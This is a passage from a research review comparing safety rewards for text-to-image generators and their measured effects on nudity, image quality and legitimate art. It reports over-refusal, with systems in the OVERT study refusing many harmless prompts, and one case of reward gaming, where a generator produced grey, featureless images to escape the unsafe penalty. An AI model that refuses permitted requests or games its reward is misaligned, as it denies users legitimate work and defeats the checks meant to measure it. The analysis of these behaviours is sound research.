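Here i is the picture's embedding, the dot measures how closely two embeddings align, and L is the length of u + 0.5v. L is the same for every picture made from one prompt, so it doesn't affect which of them scores highest. The reward is in effect a text match plus half the picture's safety score, i · v. Jeon and colleagues' reward has the same structure. Kumar and colleagues avoid training a separate classifier, but they still score each picture's safety with i · v, as they would with a classifier.

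They trained the image generator on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about objects, colours and positions, using a method that compares several pictures from the same prompt. According to their abstract, nudity detections fell from 646 to 15 and inappropriate output fell from 48.9 to 18.07 per cent. These results come from two different versions of the model, and the version with 15 detections had no safe phrases in its reward.

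| Model | All NudeNet detections | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | Bellies, armpits and feet | Flagged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 646 | 304 | 342 | 48.9% |
| Main version | 31 | 4 | 27 | 18.07% |
| Version without safe phrases | 15 | 3 | 12 | 33.43% |

More than half of the original detections were bellies, armpits and feet, which NudeNet can find in a picture of someone at the beach. (The column for breasts includes men's chests.) Without those three categories, the two trained versions are almost identical, with four detections and three, so both removed nearly all the nudity that NudeNet could find. Detections of bellies, armpits and feet may have fallen because the generator put clothes on nude figures, or because it also stopped drawing swimmers and dancers the way people asked for them, and counts of body parts can't distinguish between these explanations.

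Kumar and colleagues caution that "strict suppression may affect generalization to semantically related domains", meaning other kinds of harm. Their Q16 results support this. With the version trained without safe phrases, Q16 flagged 39.56 per cent of pictures from harassment prompts and 40.44 per cent from prompts about illegal activity, both slightly more than with the original model. The main version reduced both to about 26 per cent or less, although its unsafe prompts were all about nudity. This is a good result, but Q16 and HPSv2 both come from CLIP and may miss some of the same things. The paper doesn't test acceptable pictures related to nudity, such as breastfeeding or sculpture.

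The researchers also compared several rewards. The table shows the average unsafe score NudeNet gave to images generated from nudity prompts, and the FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of a reference set. Lower is better for both.

| Reward | Average unsafe score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.91 |
| CLIP score for safe and unsafe prompts | 0.246 | 99.59 |
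| The same, plus a fixed penalty | 0.151 | 103.40 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 167.49 |
| Safety direction | 0.002 | 98.52 |

When the reward only penalized matching unsafe prompts, the generator learned to produce structureless pictures that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe. These pictures were close to a grey square, which never gets flagged, so the reward would look successful if judged by the nudity score alone.

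The fixed penalty is the paper's closest equivalent to a yes/no reward. If a vision-language model classified a picture as matching an unsafe description, the reward fell by a set amount, such as 5. This made the generator safer than the CLIP score alone did, but FID got worse and some borderline safe pictures came out distorted.

Kumar and colleagues blame the penalty's sudden, non-differentiable jump. That can't be the whole explanation, because this kind of training doesn't need a differentiable reward. The size of the penalty may matter more. Suppose 16 pictures have rewards spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.30, the range that Kumar and colleagues' reward typically gives for harmless prompts. After the usual scaling by spread, the best and worst are more than three units apart. If a penalty takes 5 points off one picture's reward before scaling, the other 15 end up within about 0.04 of one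 another, so differences in quality or text match among them hardly influence that update. A smaller yes/no penalty might have caused less damage.

The trained generator also changed on ordinary requests. In a separate test with captions for everyday photographs, FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures rather than real ones, and argue that FID is a poor guide to how good a picture looks. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 42.08 to 47.83 per cent. However, training had included similar prompts, and accuracy rose only to 44.12 per cent when the generator was trained on nudity prompts alone.

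### Whether one continuous axis is enough

A continuous score solves some of the problems with a yes/no reward. Pictures from the same prompt rarely get the same score, so the generator nearly always receives some safety signal, and the reward doesn't drop suddenly when an image crosses a threshold.

The score still treats harm as a single quantity. One of the safe phrases is "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", so all three contribute to the same direction. A single direction can't match both Swedish and Singaporean film ratings, which weigh sex and violence so differently. The phrase "PG-rated" also makes the score depend on a standard that has changed.

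A yes/no decision also remains, but it applies to the prompt instead of the picture, because the main formula adds the safety direction only to prompts on the unsafe side of zero. Suppose an art teacher asks for a life drawing. An accurate nude has a text match of 0.30 and a safety score of −0.10, while a figure draped in a sheet has a text match of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.10. If the prompt falls just on the unsafe side, half the safety score is added to the text match (ignoring L), so the nude gets 0.25, the draped figure gets 0.30, and training favours the draped figure. If the wording puts the prompt just on the safe side, only the text match counts and training favours the nude.

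### Adding rewards for quality and the user's request

Han and Lee kept Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 unchanged and trained a small controller for each. Every four or five steps during generation, the controller checks the image and chooses how strongly, from 0 to 1, to steer it away from unsafe content.

The safety score gives NudeNet a weight of 0.4 and OpenAI's moderation service a weight of 0.6. A picture counts as unsafe if the total exceeds 0.5, so NudeNet's score alone isn't enough. If NudeNet gives a picture of a marble nude the maximum score of 1, the picture still counts as safe unless the moderation service scores it above about 0.17. The combination could therefore keep some art from being labeled unsafe, if the moderation service gives it a low score.

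Han and Lee trained a fast probe to predict the combined score during generation. Its main training target is a yes/no label, which is 1 when the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A second term trains the probe to match the score itself, but its weight is only 0.1. If the probe could predict the score exactly, these weights would make its optimal output 0 for an image scored 0.45 and 1 for an image scored 0.55, with nothing in between. In practice it gives intermediate values when its prediction is uncertain, so a reward can look graded but still be close to a yes/no label.

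The full reward has six parts:

| Part | Weight | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probe's unsafe score | 0.1, rising to 1.0 near the end | Safety while the picture forms |
| Penalty for strong steering | 0.001 | Pictures that need no correction |
| Penalty for moving away from the unsteered version | 0.05 | Subject and composition |
| Beauty of the final picture | 1.0 | Visual quality |
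| Penalty for the final unsafe score | 1.0 | Safety of the finished picture |
| Match with the original prompt | 0.5 | The user's request |

The penalty for strong steering is too small to have much effect. At full strength it is 0.001, which a fall of 0.01 in the unsafe score would offset even at the lowest weight. The penalty for moving away from the unsteered version probably does more to protect harmless pictures. The text match rewards the controller for following the request, even if the request is for pornography. None of the six parts depends on whether nudity has a medical or artistic purpose, except to the extent that the moderation service gives such pictures lower scores.

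Removing all three final rewards worsened FID from 15.76 to 18.43 and lowered the text match from 0.31 to 0.27. The rewards evidently protect quality, but because they were removed together, we can't tell how much each contributes. Removing the rewards given during generation raised the share of unsafe pictures from 19 to 31 per cent, so frequent feedback seems to matter more for safety than the final score.

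The main test again used the score from training. That score flagged 41 per cent of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from 647 I2P prompts without the controller, and 21 per cent with it. Q16, which was not used in training, flagged 43 per cent without the controller and 20 per cent with it. The improvement was just as large under Q16, which is stronger evidence than Jeon and colleagues' check provided. On prompts designed to evade safety measures, the controller reduced the share flagged by the training score from 49 to 17 per cent.

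Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe inherits the gaps and biases of the classifiers it imitates. Agreement with Q16 reduces that worry, but all these classifiers could still miss the same stereotype or flag the same statue. NudeNet may also be less reliable on generated pictures than on photographs. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence of this and uses a vision-language model instead of NudeNet as its main judge of nudity.

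### Legitimate requests among the "unsafe" prompts

Some of the prompts researchers use to test for unsafe output are requests for art. One sample nudity prompt in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* is a request for the Greek god Apollo in the style of Edward Hopper. The examples of unsafe prompts in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) include a request for a painting of Venus and "assassin striking its victim by bouguereau", a reference to the French painter William-Adolphe Bouguereau.

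An image generator may well produce explicit pictures from such prompts. But a test that counts only flagged pictures may also penalize a generator for painting Apollo nude, like a classical statue, when a picture of him in a shirt would pass. Part of the reported improvement in safety could therefore come from the generator producing less acceptable art. To find out how much, someone would have to judge each picture against its prompt.

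Training prompts can be even less specific. *ForceForget* (2026) trains an image generator on a small pool of general terms, including "nudity", "naked" and "erotic". Its safety reward is a weighted combination of a classifier's "Neutral" and "Porn" scores. With prompts this general, the safety reward doesn't train the generator to treat a naked figure in an anatomy lesson differently from one in pornography.

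Concept erasure, a family of methods for removing a subject from an image generator, can affect more than the intended subject. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared several of these methods by counting body parts in their output. SalUn, which learned from a set of unsafe pictures, came to associate the entire human body with nudity. Methods that changed how the generator represented the word "nudity" avoided this side effect. SalUn doesn't use reinforcement learning, so the result shows that this side effect can happen but isn't direct evidence of how often a safety reward causes it.

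### Refusals of harmless requests

The best measurements of how much legitimate content is lost come from complete image systems. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful ones. The prompts cover nine categories, including privacy, copyright, sexual content and violence. One harmless prompt is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game *Minecraft*.

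The researchers used 1,800 of the harmless prompts for the main comparison. They counted a response as a refusal if the system returned no picture or a completely masked one. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models classified the picture as harmless.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
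|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, through its API | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report that systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL·E 3's API refused about half as many harmless prompts as FLUX1.1 Pro and still responded safely to more harmful ones. Some over-refusal therefore comes from failing to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones, rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

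For example, in the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5 per cent of the harmless prompts but only 58.4 per cent of the harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74 per cent of the harmless prompts and 67 per cent of the harmful ones. The researchers describe one pair of prompts in which a model refused to draw a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted the realistic version.

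All of these systems are now old, and the refusal rates overstate how often they would have refused ordinary users, because the researchers deliberately kept prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. The researchers also checked samples by hand and found that, in every category, more than 92 per cent of the prompts that had passed as harmless were in fact harmless.

*OVERT* can't show whether training on a safety reward causes over-refusal. It tests whole systems, which may combine prompt filters, image filters and changes to the generator, and Cheng and colleagues left out methods that retrain the generator to forget unwanted content. Their measure counts only refusals, so it would also miss the kind of loss that reward training is most likely to cause, where the system returns an image but hides what was requested, for example by covering every anatomical figure with a sheet.

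Their attempt to reduce refusals shows that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning. They had a language model reword harmless prompts to sound safer. In ChatGPT, refusals of harmless prompts about sexual content fell from 36.5 to 7 per cent, but when the researchers themselves compared the old and new prompts, only 66.2 per cent had kept their meaning. For illegal activities, the figure was 44 per cent. Jeon and colleagues measured faithfulness with an automatic score for how well a picture matches its prompt, and a similar check by people might have found losses that the score missed.

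### The experiments still missing

None of these papers separately measures the effect on medical, artistic or news pictures. Han and Lee's harmless prompts are captions for everyday photographs, and Kumar and colleagues' are mostly about objects and their arrangement. Such prompts can reveal blurred scenes or missing objects, but they are a poor test for anatomical drawings, classical nudes or photographs of war, which are much closer to what the classifiers flag.

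None of the papers cleanly compares yes/no, graded and multi-part rewards. Kumar and colleagues add a fixed penalty to a continuous score rather than replacing the score with a label. Han and Lee remove groups of rewards but never change only the form of the safety score. Comparing results across papers doesn't help, because the generators, prompts and training methods all differ.

A direct experiment would train separate copies of one generator on the same prompts, rewarding one with the classifier's yes/no label, another with its graded score, and a third with a set of attributes that includes exceptions for medicine, art and news. All the copies should stay equally close to the original model, so that the effect of stronger training isn't mistaken for the effect of a different reward.

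The test prompts would need to come in pairs, such as one asking for an anatomical drawing and one asking for a pornographic picture with similar nudity. People who know the intended use would judge whether each picture fulfilled the request and was acceptable for that use. They should also check pictures that every classifier passed.

Comparing three rewards would not require an enormous budget. Kumar and colleagues report that a full training run took about 72 GPU hours, so three runs for each reward would take roughly 650. Repeating the runs would show whether a difference came from the reward or from chance. Testing each trained copy on about 80 requests of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80 to 60 per cent in the share fulfilled.
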